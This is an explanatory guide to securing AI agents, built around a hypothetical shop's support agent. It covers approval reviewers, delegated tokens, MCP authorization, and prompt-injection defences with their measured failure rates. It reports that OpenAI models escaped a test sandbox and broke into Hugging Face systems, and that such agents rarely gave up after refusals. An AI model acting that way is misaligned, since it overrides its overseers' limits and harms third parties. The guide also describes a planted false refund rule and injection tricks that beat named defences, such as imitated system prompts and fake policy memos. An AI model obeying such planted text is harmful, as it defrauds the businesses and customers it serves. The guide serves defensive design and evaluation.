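The companies' figures look much better than those from an outside test, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). On operations tasks, the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that went outside the permitted scope. The tasks were deliberately vague, and 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that neither the request nor any tool result mentioned, such as a rule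 that the user may delete only their own files.

Once the researchers stated the scope in the request, the reviewers missed 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. Switching to a stronger model did not reliably help. The shop should therefore tell its reviewer that refunds go to the original card. A reviewer told only that the agent handles refunds has little basis for blocking a $90 refund to an outside account.

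Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison may make manual approval look worse than it is, because people may choose it for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

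### What the rates mean for 10,000 calls a day

Harmful calls are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than catches. Suppose 10 of the shop's 10,000 daily calls are harmful, and its reviewer has auto mode's rates of 0.4% and 17%:

- Harmful calls caught: 10 × 0.83 = 8.3
- Harmful calls missed: 10 × 0.17 = 1.7
- Harmless calls stopped: 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40

Each day, the reviewer blocks about 8 harmful calls and 40 harmless ones, and misses 2 harmful ones. About one block in six is correct, and if just one call a day were harmful, that would fall to about one in 50. A person could check all 48 blocks in under half an hour, but may start approving the calls without checking them carefully after finding that most of the blocks are mistakes. Letting the agent try a safer route first, as auto mode does, reduces how many blocks reach a person.

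These numbers are averages from coding work, and they don't show how misses cluster. The 14 fraudulent refunds shared the same planted rule, amount and destination, so a reviewer that accepted the first would probably have accepted the rest. If it judged each refund independently, the chance of its missing all 14 would be practically zero.

### A test on a past incident

OpenAI models escaped a test sandbox in July 2026 and then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Auto-review was not running at the time. OpenAI later tested it on some of the rollouts, the recorded runs of the agents. In its August report on the incident, OpenAI said that, based on preliminary results, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each rollout tested.

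This is encouraging, but the recordings don't show how the agents would have reacted to a refusal. In live use, they would have learned why the reviewer blocked them and could have tried something else, and OpenAI found that these models rarely gave up. However, Codex stops an agent after repeated refusals, which might have ended the runs early.

OpenAI does not report how many rollouts it tested or how many harmless actions auto-review would also have flagged, and a reviewer that flagged everything would do just as well on this measure. It is unclear which actions would have reached the reviewer in practice. Trębacz and colleagues warn that actions within an agent's sandbox never reach auto-review, and the agents got out through a package server that OpenAI had let them use.

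### Whether approval only shifts the blame

A critic could argue that approval prompts protect the company more than the user, and Yan's study offers some support. One group of participants wrote standing rules that told the assistant to allow a kind of action, ask about it or never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of the assistant's requests. The assistant initiated all 148 actions beyond the task that went ahead in this group, but anyone auditing the logs would find a person's explicit approval for 133 of them. When people refuse only 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts, their consent is poor evidence that they accepted the risk.

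This is a good argument against asking users to approve every action, but a weaker one against asking them to approve a few. Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they push back on some kinds of request. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the most detailed prompt more than halved unsafe approvals.

Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without approving each step. Experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupt it more often, in 9% of turns versus 5%. This approach works when a programmer is watching the screen. Nobody watches the shop's agent work through 2,000 tickets, so the harness has to hold the riskiest calls until someone approves or rejects them. If that person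 approves a bad call, some of the responsibility lies with whoever designed the approval prompt.

### What an approval record must hold

To assign that responsibility fairly, an investigator needs to know what the approver knew. For each decision, the shop should keep:

- the exact text that the approver saw, including the call's arguments
- the decision
- who or what made it, meaning a named member of staff or a particular model version with its instructions
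- when the prompt appeared and when the answer came

The record should show when the prompt appeared and when it was approved, because an approval one second after a long prompt suggests that nobody read it. If the reviewer is a model, the record should also include the reasons it gave. Yang, Zhou and colleagues could not explain 10 of the 17 misses in one Codex run because the complete reasons had not been saved. The stated reasons may not reflect the real cause of a decision, but they can show which rule the reviewer overlooked.

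If the shop's record for the T-481 note contained only the word "approved", nobody could tell whether the approver knew that the refund rule came from a customer.

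## Giving the agent an identity and permissions

When the shop's agent requests a refund, the refund system accepts or rejects the request based largely on the credential sent with it. The shop therefore has to choose what kind of credential its agent uses.

The simpler kind of credential is a key to a service account, an account that belongs to a program and has its own rights. The shop's agent has a key that gives it access to every customer's orders. The alternative is a delegated credential, a token that lets the agent act for a named user, within that user's rights and for a limited time. If the shop used delegated credentials, the harness would get a new token for each ticket.

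An agent that borrows a system administrator's full rights through delegation can do far more damage than one with a small service account. Some jobs also need their own account because they run at night, when no user is logged in. But if a support agent serves thousands of people through a single service account, that account has to hold enough rights for all of them at once.

### The confused deputy

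An account like this can make the agent a confused deputy, like the hypothetical update agent that deleted firewall logs for an insider who wasn't allowed to delete them. Suppose a customer asks the agent to confirm the delivery address on order 7731, which belongs to somebody else. The shop's website would not show the customer that order, but the agent can open it because the order system checks only the agent's key, not the customer's rights. The agent then sends the customer the address.

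If the call carried the customer's own rights instead, the order system would refuse it, however persuasive the ticket was.

### A delegated call, step by step

At the shop, a delegated call would work like this:

1. The customer logs in to the website and opens a ticket. The login system issues a signed statement of who she is.
2. The harness sends this statement, along with the agent's own credential, to an authorization server, the system that issues tokens. The server checks both and exchanges them for a new token that names the customer and the agent.
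3. The new token has a narrow scope, which is the set of actions it permits. Here it permits reading this customer's orders and refunding the one in the ticket.
4. The token expires after 15 minutes, long enough for a typical ticket.
5. The harness attaches the token to the call. The order system checks that the shop's authorization server issued it, that it has not expired, that it names the order system as its intended recipient, and that its scope covers the request.
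6. When the ticket closes, the harness asks the authorization server to revoke the token.

The token should stay in the harness and out of the model's context, since an injected instruction could otherwise get the model to email it to someone.

Revocation may not take effect immediately. Many services verify a token by checking the issuer's signature without contacting the issuer, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. The 15-minute limit on token lifetime restricts how long a revoked token can still be used.

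Refunds need one more rule, because a customer can see her orders but has no right to issue herself a refund. The refund system therefore uses both names in the token. The agent's name gives permission to issue refunds, and the customer's name limits those refunds to her own orders.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, criticises the usual shortcut of giving an agent a long-lived key. Anyone who obtains the key can use it, and companies often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Anyone who obtains an ordinary token can also use it until it expires. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the caller to prove that it also holds a secret key tied to the token. A thief who copies only the token can't use it, but an attacker who has taken over the harness may be able to use the secret key as well.

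### What a hijacked agent can reach at the shop

The table compares the two credentials when an attacker has made the model follow hostile instructions. It leaves out the limits inside the shop's tools, which apply with either credential.

| What the attacker tries | Key for all customers | Token for one ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Read another customer's orders | Works | Refused |
| Refund another customer's order | Works | Refused |
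| Save a false refund rule to memory | Works | Refused, if the scope leaves out saving notes |
| Send this customer's refund to an outside account | Works | Works, unless the scope fixes the destination |
| Use a stolen copy after the ticket closes | Works until the shop replaces the key | Works for 15 minutes at most |

The tokens alone would not have stopped the 14 fraudulent refunds, because the false rule was already in memory by day 2 and each later ticket would have come with a valid token to refund that customer's order. The token for T-481 could have stopped the attack a day earlier, at 10:02, if its scope had not included saving notes.

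A more detailed scope would also have helped on day 2. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, a standard for describing a permission precisely. The shop could use it to allow a refund of up to $90, on one named order, to the original card.

The difference is larger if a thief copies credentials, because the old key would expose every customer at once. With 2,000 tickets spread evenly over the day and 15-minute tokens, about 21 tokens are valid at any moment, so a thief who copied them all could reach about 21 customers for up to 15 minutes. A thief who stayed in the harness for three hours and collected new tokens as they arrived could reach about 270.

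These figures hold only if the harness cannot get a token for an arbitrary customer. If the authorization server issues tokens on the harness's request alone, an attacker who controls the harness can get one for every customer. The server should also require the signed statement from the customer's recent login.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Client companies connected it to their own systems, especially Salesforce, where they keep customer records, by granting it tokens under OAuth, a standard that many web services use for delegated access. Attackers stole these tokens and used them against Salesforce customers from about 8 to 18 August 2025. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

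The thieves used the tokens directly, so defences against prompt injection would have made no difference.

The theft affected so many organisations because a single supplier held tokens for all of them. The tokens' scope determined what the thieves could take from each one. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the theft, lists queries for users, accounts, sales opportunities and support cases, including one for up to 10,000 cases. The thieves then searched the exported data for passwords and cloud access keys, which could have given them access to other systems. They could not have exported support cases with a token that only let Drift add sales contacts.

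Narrower access limited how much email the thieves could read. On 9 August they used tokens for a related product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could reach only accounts whose owners had connected them to Drift, not others at the same companies.

The tokens' lifetime determined how long the thieves could continue. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's alert to clients, the intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June. The alert doesn't give an exact date for the token theft, but if it happened by the end of June, the tokens still worked more than five weeks later. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the earliest known misuse.

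Larsen and colleagues advise companies to set session timeouts, which limit how long a stolen session lasts. But the thieves had also taken refresh tokens, which are used to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. A 15-minute access token gives little protection if the thief also has a refresh token that works for months. One remedy is rotation, where each refresh token works only once and is replaced when used. If a thief and the real owner both try to use the same refresh token, the second attempt reveals the theft.

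### Agents that hand work to other agents

Suppose the shop adds a delivery agent, and the support agent asks it to find a missing parcel. The easy method is for the support agent's harness to pass on the support agent's token. The delivery agent could then issue refunds too, and the refund log would record them under the support agent's name.

A safer method is a second exchange, in which the harness trades the support agent's token for one that names the delivery agent and permits only reading this order's delivery status. At this and every later handover, the authorization server should ensure that the new token grants no rights that the old one lacked.

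NIST notes that Transaction Tokens, a specification in development, would pass authorization details down such chains so that rights shrink as agents delegate them. WorkOS, which sells login software, reports that NIST treats longer chains, in which one agent starts a second that then calls a third, as an open question. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 white paper by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues for the OpenID Foundation, the body behind a widely used login standard, also discusses such chains, as well as agents that act for several users at once.

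Narrowing an agent's permissions doesn't guarantee that the agent will use the remaining ones for their original purpose. A delivery agent with a valid token for one customer's address can still send that address to the wrong person.

### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A program called an MCP server offers the tools, and an MCP client on the agent's side calls them. The revision in force in late 2026 is dated 28 July.

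Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. Servers that clients reach over the web should follow the protocol's OAuth-based rules if they support authorization. Servers that run on the user's own machine and exchange plain text with the client take credentials, possibly a fixed key, from their environment. A company cannot assume that a tool checks permissions just because it uses the protocol.

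If a web server follows the rules, it refuses the client's first request, which arrives without a token, and can list the scopes the client needs. The client sends the user's browser to an authorization server, where the user logs in and consents. The client then receives a token for that particular MCP server, which must reject any token obtained for a different service. If the agent later makes a call that needs a scope its token lacks, the server refuses the call and names the missing scope, and the client can request a new token that includes it.

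On long tasks, this last step can leave an agent with a very broad token. Each time the client needs another permission, it requests the new scopes together with all those it requested before, so that earlier operations keep working. The shop would avoid this buildup by starting each ticket with a new, narrow token.

A server that calls another service must get a separate token for that service. Forwarding the client's token can bypass controls such as rate limits. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that forwarding also makes incidents harder to investigate, because the other service's logs may show the wrong source for the requests.

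The same guidance describes a confused deputy within the login process. An MCP server that acts as a go-between may use one fixed identity with another service, whichever client it is working for. Once a user has approved that identity, the other service records the consent in a cookie in the user's browser. An attacker registers their own client with the go-between and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the other service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the attacker gains access to the user's account. The go-between has to prevent this by asking the user to approve each client separately.

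According to *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), the July revision mostly clarifies how established OAuth practices apply to agents. One change requires clients to check which authorization server sent a login response whenever the response names one. This makes it harder for a malicious server to obtain credentials that belong to an honest one.

A separate extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, has been stable since June 2026 and moves consent from the employee to the company. An employee logs in once through the company's identity provider, the system that manages its logins. If the employee's role allows access, the provider issues a signed assertion, which the client exchanges for a token from the MCP server's authorization server. The Model Context Protocol blog lists Okta as the first supported identity provider and Anthropic's Claude products among the clients.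 Atlassian, which makes workplace software, has offered the extension in a private beta. It still issues its own limited token after checking the assertion.

Employees no longer see a consent screen for each server. This probably reduces protection only slightly, because people approve such screens so readily, and the company gains a single record of who has access to what. But one mistake by an administrator can give a whole department's agents access to the wrong system.

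### NIST and OpenID standards work

Much of the technology for delegated access predates agents, and standards bodies are still working out how to apply it to them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper for NIST published in February, proposed a practical demonstration with commercially available technology and drew more than 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a conference talk on 10 November, describes the demonstration as still planned.

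In August, NIST published a post recommending that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and rights, tied to the person or system that operates it. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. In September, NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also finalised guidance on protecting tokens. It covers how to issue, verify and revoke them, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

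The OpenID Foundation's white paper describes the methods already available and sets an agenda for the remaining problems. Its March 2026 response to NIST (OpenID Foundation, 2026) describes a mismatch between the fine-grained permissions that agents and their users expect and what companies' identity systems provide. The shop can follow most of this advice now, since OAuth already supports short-lived tokens with narrow scopes. Designing a system around long chains of agents from different companies would be riskier until the standards settle.

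### One identity per agent, or fewer to manage

The main argument for separate identities is that a company can restrict, trace or switch off one agent without affecting the rest. If three agents share a key and one starts misbehaving, replacing the key stops all three. The shared key must also permit everything any of the three agents needs.

Separate identities are a burden, though, because someone has to create each one, set its permissions, review them and delete the account when the agent is retired. SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front line of enterprise security* (2026) reports that agents now number in the thousands, and that experts want each to have a human owner and to receive access only when it needs it. A company that creates thousands of accounts by hand will forget some of them, and NIST warns that agents may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access.

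A small company with careful staff might reasonably prefer three well-kept accounts to 300 neglected ones, but it has much less reason to when software issues the credentials and they expire automatically. The shop can also treat its support agent as one agent instead of creating a new account for each of its 2,000 daily tickets. It would register the agent once, with a named owner, and put the ticket number in each short-lived token. The delivery agent and the nightly accounting program would each have their own registration, so the shop would have three to review.

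### What investigators can learn from an identity

Suppose instead that the support agent, the accounting program and two employees shared one refund key. At 17:10 on day 2, the refund log would show that someone had used the key 14 times. An investigator could not tell from the log whether the agent, the program, an employee or a thief had made the refunds.

With separate identities and a token for each ticket, every log entry would include the support agent's identity, the customer it was acting for and the ticket. The investigator could find those 14 tickets directly and examine what the agent had read. They could then use the memory system's log to trace the false rule to T-481 and the customer who wrote it.

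When an agent uses a person's own login, the log shows the person acting. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, notes that borrowed user tokens, like shared accounts, make actions difficult to attribute. Kotz summarises industry comments to NIST requesting records that distinguish what a person intended from what an agent carried out. A token that names both the person and the agent supplies part of that record, but the customer's actual request is in the ticket.

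A thief with a stolen token appears in the log under the same names as the real agent. After the Drift theft, Larsen and colleagues told companies to examine the activity of Drift's account in Salesforce and to search for particular network addresses and client programs. The thieves had deleted their query jobs, but the logs survived. The shop should also record the network address behind each call. A refund issued under the support agent's name from a computer outside the shop's systems would suggest a stolen token. If the refund came from the shop's own harness, investigators would look instead at what the model had read.

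## Training and filters against prompt injection

The false refund rule in ticket T-481 caused losses because the model read it and acted on it. The shop can try to make the model ignore such text, or to catch it before the model reads it. Both approaches reduce the share of injections that succeed, and model developers now publish figures for how often attacks still succeed. Those figures depend heavily on the attacker's skill and number of tries.

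### How each defence works

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, with the operator's system prompt first, the user's messages second, and text from web pages, emails or tool results last. They train it on many examples in which lower-ranked text contradicts higher-ranked text, and reward it for following the higher-ranked text.

Ranking instructions by source works only if the model can tell where a piece of text came from, and Ye and colleagues found that models often judge this by the text's style instead of its role tag. Ranking also helps only when instructions conflict. If the shop's system prompt doesn't say where refunds go, a ticket that names a new account for the refund doesn't conflict with the prompt.

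OpenAI trains models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. According to The Hacker News (2026), GPT-Red and a varied set of defending models learn at the same time. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a real failure, such as a successful injection, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and completing their original tasks. Without the reward for completing tasks, a defender could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

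A company that rents its model usually can't retrain it, but it can change how it presents untrusted text to the model. Spotlighting uses special delimiters to separate trusted text from the rest and tells the model which parts to follow. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the model reads it last. Both methods take little effort to add, but neither can force the model to ignore instructions in the untrusted text.

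An injection classifier is a separate model that scans a ticket, web page or tool result and scores how much it resembles an attack. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the harness discards the text or stops the task. Developers usually train these classifiers on ordinary text and known attacks, so the classifiers depend on new attacks resembling old ones. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more messages from honest customers. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the shop's tickets, staff would have 20 extra tickets to handle each day.

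DataSentinel detects prompt injection by asking a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the text under test. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed an instruction in the text. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from something in those results rather than from the user's request.

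A final filter can check what the agent sends out. OpenAI's Safe Url, according to an article on the site of the crypto exchange MEXC, detects when a manipulated ChatGPT is about to send conversation data to a third party. It shows the user the data and blocks the transfer unless the user confirms it. The shop could similarly scan outgoing emails for other customers' addresses. Such a check works only if it recognises the data, and an attacker can ask the model to reword or encode it. It also would not have stopped the 14 refunds, which sent out money and no secret text.

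### How researchers test these defences

Many researchers use *AgentDojo* (2024), a simulated workplace with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes its four settings, which are office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging. Each test case combines:

- a user task, such as summarising unread emails and forwarding the summary to a team lead
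- an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar events to an outside server
- injected text, which the test places where a stranger's words would naturally appear, such as in the body of an email

After the run, ordinary code checks the simulated systems to see whether the agent sent the email or transferred the money. In a version for the shop, the user could ask the agent to settle a complaint about a broken grinder, while the attacker tries to get a refund sent to a specific outside account. The injected text would go in the ticket, and the code would check the refund table for that account.

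*AgentDojo* also checks whether the agent can achieve the attacker's goal when a user directly asks for it. Otherwise, an agent would look very secure simply because it couldn't operate the refund tool.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* gives the example of an email containing a malicious prompt. The attack succeeds if the agent discloses sensitive information, and fails if the agent summarises the email as the user asked.

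Researchers must also measure how many clean tasks the agent completes with the defence on. Suppose the shop's agent receives 2,000 honest tickets a day and settles 80% of them without a filter and 72% with one. With the filter, it settles 160 fewer honest tickets a day, however many attacks the filter stops. *StepGuard* (2026), which tests a guard model that checks tool calls before they run, reports both attack success and completed tasks for this reason.

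*StepGuard* also uses a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, in which some third-party instructions are helpful. A defence that made the agent ignore every instruction in outside text would score well on a test where all such instructions were hostile, but it would be useless at the shop. A customer's request to "please send the replacement to my office" is an instruction in untrusted text, and the agent should usually follow it.

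### Attacks tuned to the defence

Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks shows only how it handles those attacks, while a real attacker can study the defence and change the text until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against a particular defence. The original evaluations of most of the 12 had found attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

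Their attacks run in a loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how well each one works, keeps the best and uses them to produce the next batch. The researchers carried this out in four ways:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write better attacks from the scores of earlier ones.
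- Search works like breeding, with a language model suggesting mutations of the most successful texts.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, competed online to break the defences.

For each defence, the team chose the attack method it thought most likely to work. *AgentDojo*'s fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and a reported 2% against a model trained with MetaSecAlign, a form of safety training. The table shows the results of adapted attacks on the ten defences aimed at prompt injection.

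| Defence | Type | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marking or repeating text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

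The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, aim to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content out of the model. Adaptive attacks beat RPO 98% of the time and Circuit Breakers 100% of the time.

The successful injections show why each defence failed. Prompt Sandwiching emphasises the user's task, so the injected text presented the malicious steps as prerequisites for that task. Against StruQ, the injected text imitated a system prompt. Against MELON, it instructed the model to disregard the malicious instructions if it was only summarising a file, so the suspicious call appeared in only one of the two runs that MELON compares.

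One text that got past the Protect AI classifier looked like an office memo about a new company policy, which required staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain tracking file. A classifier strict enough to catch that would also flag many genuine memos. The rule in T-481 poses the same difficulty, because a false statement about where refunds go looks much like a true one.

These conditions favoured the attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power, and their search attack on the classifiers could see each classifier's confidence score, which someone writing tickets to the shop could not see. But the human competitors had only limited information and feedback, and they still succeeded in every case. In a comparison on selected scenarios, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time and the humans, as a group, 100%. The study doesn't measure how much effort each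 defence adds for an attacker, and its success rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed.

Automated attackers have since improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful indirect injection against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Humans did better than automated attackers in the 2025 study, though the tests and the people were different.

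The newest training may protect models better than StruQ or MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues note that, in image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks quickly failed, while training that generated fresh attacks against the model as it learned gave meaningful protection against attacks of the same kind. GPT-Red applies the second method to language models. It is unclear how well a model trained this way would resist attacks that GPT-Red never learned to produce.

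### Figures for the 2026 models

Developers publish injection results in system cards, which describe a new model's safety tests. OpenAI published the system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October. According to the Chinese financial journalist 鲍 in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, the card shows that Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injection attacks and Luna resisted 95.80%. The table shows these results as attack success rates.

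| Model | Test | Attack success | Attempts allowed | Adaptive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Overriding higher-ranking instructions | 0.01% | Not given by 鲍 | In part |
| GPT-6 Luna | Overriding higher-ranking instructions | 0.21% | Not given by 鲍 | In part |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% | Not given by 鲍 | In part |
| GPT-6 Luna | Indirect injection | 4.20% | Not given by 鲍 | In part |
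| Claude Fable 5 | Injection in coding work | 0.41% | 200 per scenario | Yes |

OpenAI's tests count as partly adaptive because they used GPT-Red, which learns by attacking a range of models. OpenAI had also used GPT-Red to train the GPT-6 models before testing them, so an attacker unlike GPT-Red might succeed more often.

The Claude figure comes from Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised Anthropic's June card. The previous Opus 4.8 scored 2.09% on the same test. The 0.41% could be the share of single attempts that succeeded, in which case 200 independent attempts on one scenario would have a 56% chance of at least one success. It could also be the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded, which would mean the model is far harder to break.

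Anthropic also reported in June that Mythos 5, which shares its injection results with Fable 5, had the best score yet on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. But on coding and computer-use tests, Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview, so newer models are not always more resistant.

A comparable figure for Google's Gemini 4 is harder to find. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark bases its attacks on ones seen in the real world. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells AI security, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses. But if the claim is right, the lack of successful attacks on other benchmarks is partly because those attacks were too weak. Google says that, in general, weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible a system is.

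Older scores are now history, though they show how the tests have changed:

- In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) credited constant automated attacks with helping to make Gemini 2.5 its most secure model family at the time.
- In December 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 against known injection attacks.
- In February 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 separated results by setting and number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of first attempts did when the model operated a graphical interface.
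- In August 2026, OpenAI put indirect attacks at 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

If OpenAI used the same indirect test in August and October, Sol improved between the two versions and Luna got worse. TechRepublic cautions that such percentages measure successes in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in production. The shop's agent resembles neither a coding tool nor a graphical interface, so the shop would learn more by attacking its own agent with the kinds of ticket it handles.

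It would also need the system card for the exact model it uses. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has a separate section on prompt injection in agents. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed that card the same month in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once, just as daily opportunities raise the chance that a model will break a written rule. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

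| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 2.87% | 25% | 95% | Almost 100% |

Real attempts are not independent, because attacks always fail for some goals or settings and often succeed for others. An average success rate hides this difference. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success for half of the attacker's possible goals and 0% for the rest. The average is 1%, but an attacker who picks one goal at random and tries 100 times has only a 43% chance of succeeding.

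The Opus 4.6 results show how large this effect can be. If attempts were independent, the 17.8% attack success rate on the first attempt would imply 86% after ten attempts and practically 100% after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, lower than the rate expected from ten independent attempts. With Anthropic's additional safeguards on, it was 57.1%.

Learning has the opposite effect. In the loop that Nasr and colleagues used, each batch builds on the best of the last, so later attempts are more likely to succeed than early ones. Once a text works, the attacker can also reuse it and may succeed again immediately. A published single-attempt rate is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker will achieve, and the formula is best used as a warning that a small chance of success may grow with repeated attempts.

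### How low a rate has to be

A lower attack success rate arguably protects the shop even if it never reaches zero. The attack through T-481 earned the attacker $1,260. At a 1% success rate, an attacker needs 100 tickets on average, so each ticket is worth $12.60, well above the cost of writing it. At 0.01%, they need 10,000 tickets, each worth about 13 cents. Somebody would also notice 10,000 tickets, which is five days of the shop's entire volume. Despite their results, Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

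This argument assumes that the attacker has to practise on the shop's own agent. An attacker could instead rent the same model, build a rough copy of the support agent and try thousands of texts in private. The shop would then see only the one that worked. The copy would be imperfect, since the attacker doesn't know the shop's system prompt or filter. But the shop shouldn't rely on that ignorance, because OpenAI treats attacking real systems with such incomplete knowledge as the ultimate test for GPT-Red. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should not count as truly secure if an attacker can break it with a day of computing on ordinary rented hardware.

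The opposing view is that no attack success rate above zero is acceptable where a single successful attack would be ruinous. Testing also cannot show that the rate is zero. If 200 independent attempts all fail, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

Which view is right depends on how much harm a successful injection could do. Suppose the shop receives ten hostile tickets a day and each has a 0.01% chance of working. Over a year, the chance of at least one success is about 31%. If the most a success can cost is the $6,000 that the shop's refund caps allow in three hours, the expected loss is at most about $2,200 a year, and a filter that halved the success rate would be worth up to $1,100 a year. But if the agent can email the whole customer list to a stranger, a 31% chance each year is far too high, and even 3% would be. For that action, the shop needs a design that prevents the harm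 even when the model follows injected instructions.

### What a filter adds to the record

A classifier produces a score and a verdict for each text it scans, and both can help an investigator. The shop should save them with the exact text, the ticket number, the time, the threshold and the classifier's version. Without the version, an investigator who rescans the text later may learn only how an updated classifier scores it.

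The classifier's score is useful even when a ticket passes. Suppose T-481 scored 0.46 against a threshold of 0.50. The harness would have let it through, but after the fraud an investigator could sort the previous day's 2,000 tickets by score and read the highest ones first. A flag is more direct evidence, since it shows when and by what route suspicious text arrived. It doesn't show that the text caused the refunds, because the ticket may have been honest, or the model may have ignored a hostile one.

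The shop should also record scans that found nothing. If it logs only flags, nobody can tell whether the classifier scanned a ticket and passed it, timed out, or never received it. Many companies scan what users type but could easily overlook a saved note or a tool result.

A recorded pass from the classifier is weak evidence that a ticket is harmless if a skilled attacker could have written it. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain ticket caused the refunds, and then learns that the classifier passed it. The classifier passes 99% of honest tickets. If it missed only 2% of hostile ones, as a test with fixed attacks might suggest, the estimate should fall to about 2%. If it misses 90% of texts that an attacker has tuned to evade it, which is close to what Nasr and colleagues found, the estimate should fall only to 48%. An investigator who relied on the test with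 fixed attacks would probably stop looking at the ticket that held the false rule.

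## Designs that limit damage when an injection succeeds

An attacker who plants instructions in a support ticket can use a shop's agent to steal customer data only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send data out. Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, even if the attacker fully controls what the model does.

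### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrusted input
- **B:** it can reach private data or sensitive systems
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally

C covers other actions besides sending data out, including refunds. If an agent needs all three, a person must approve its actions or another reliable check must validate them.

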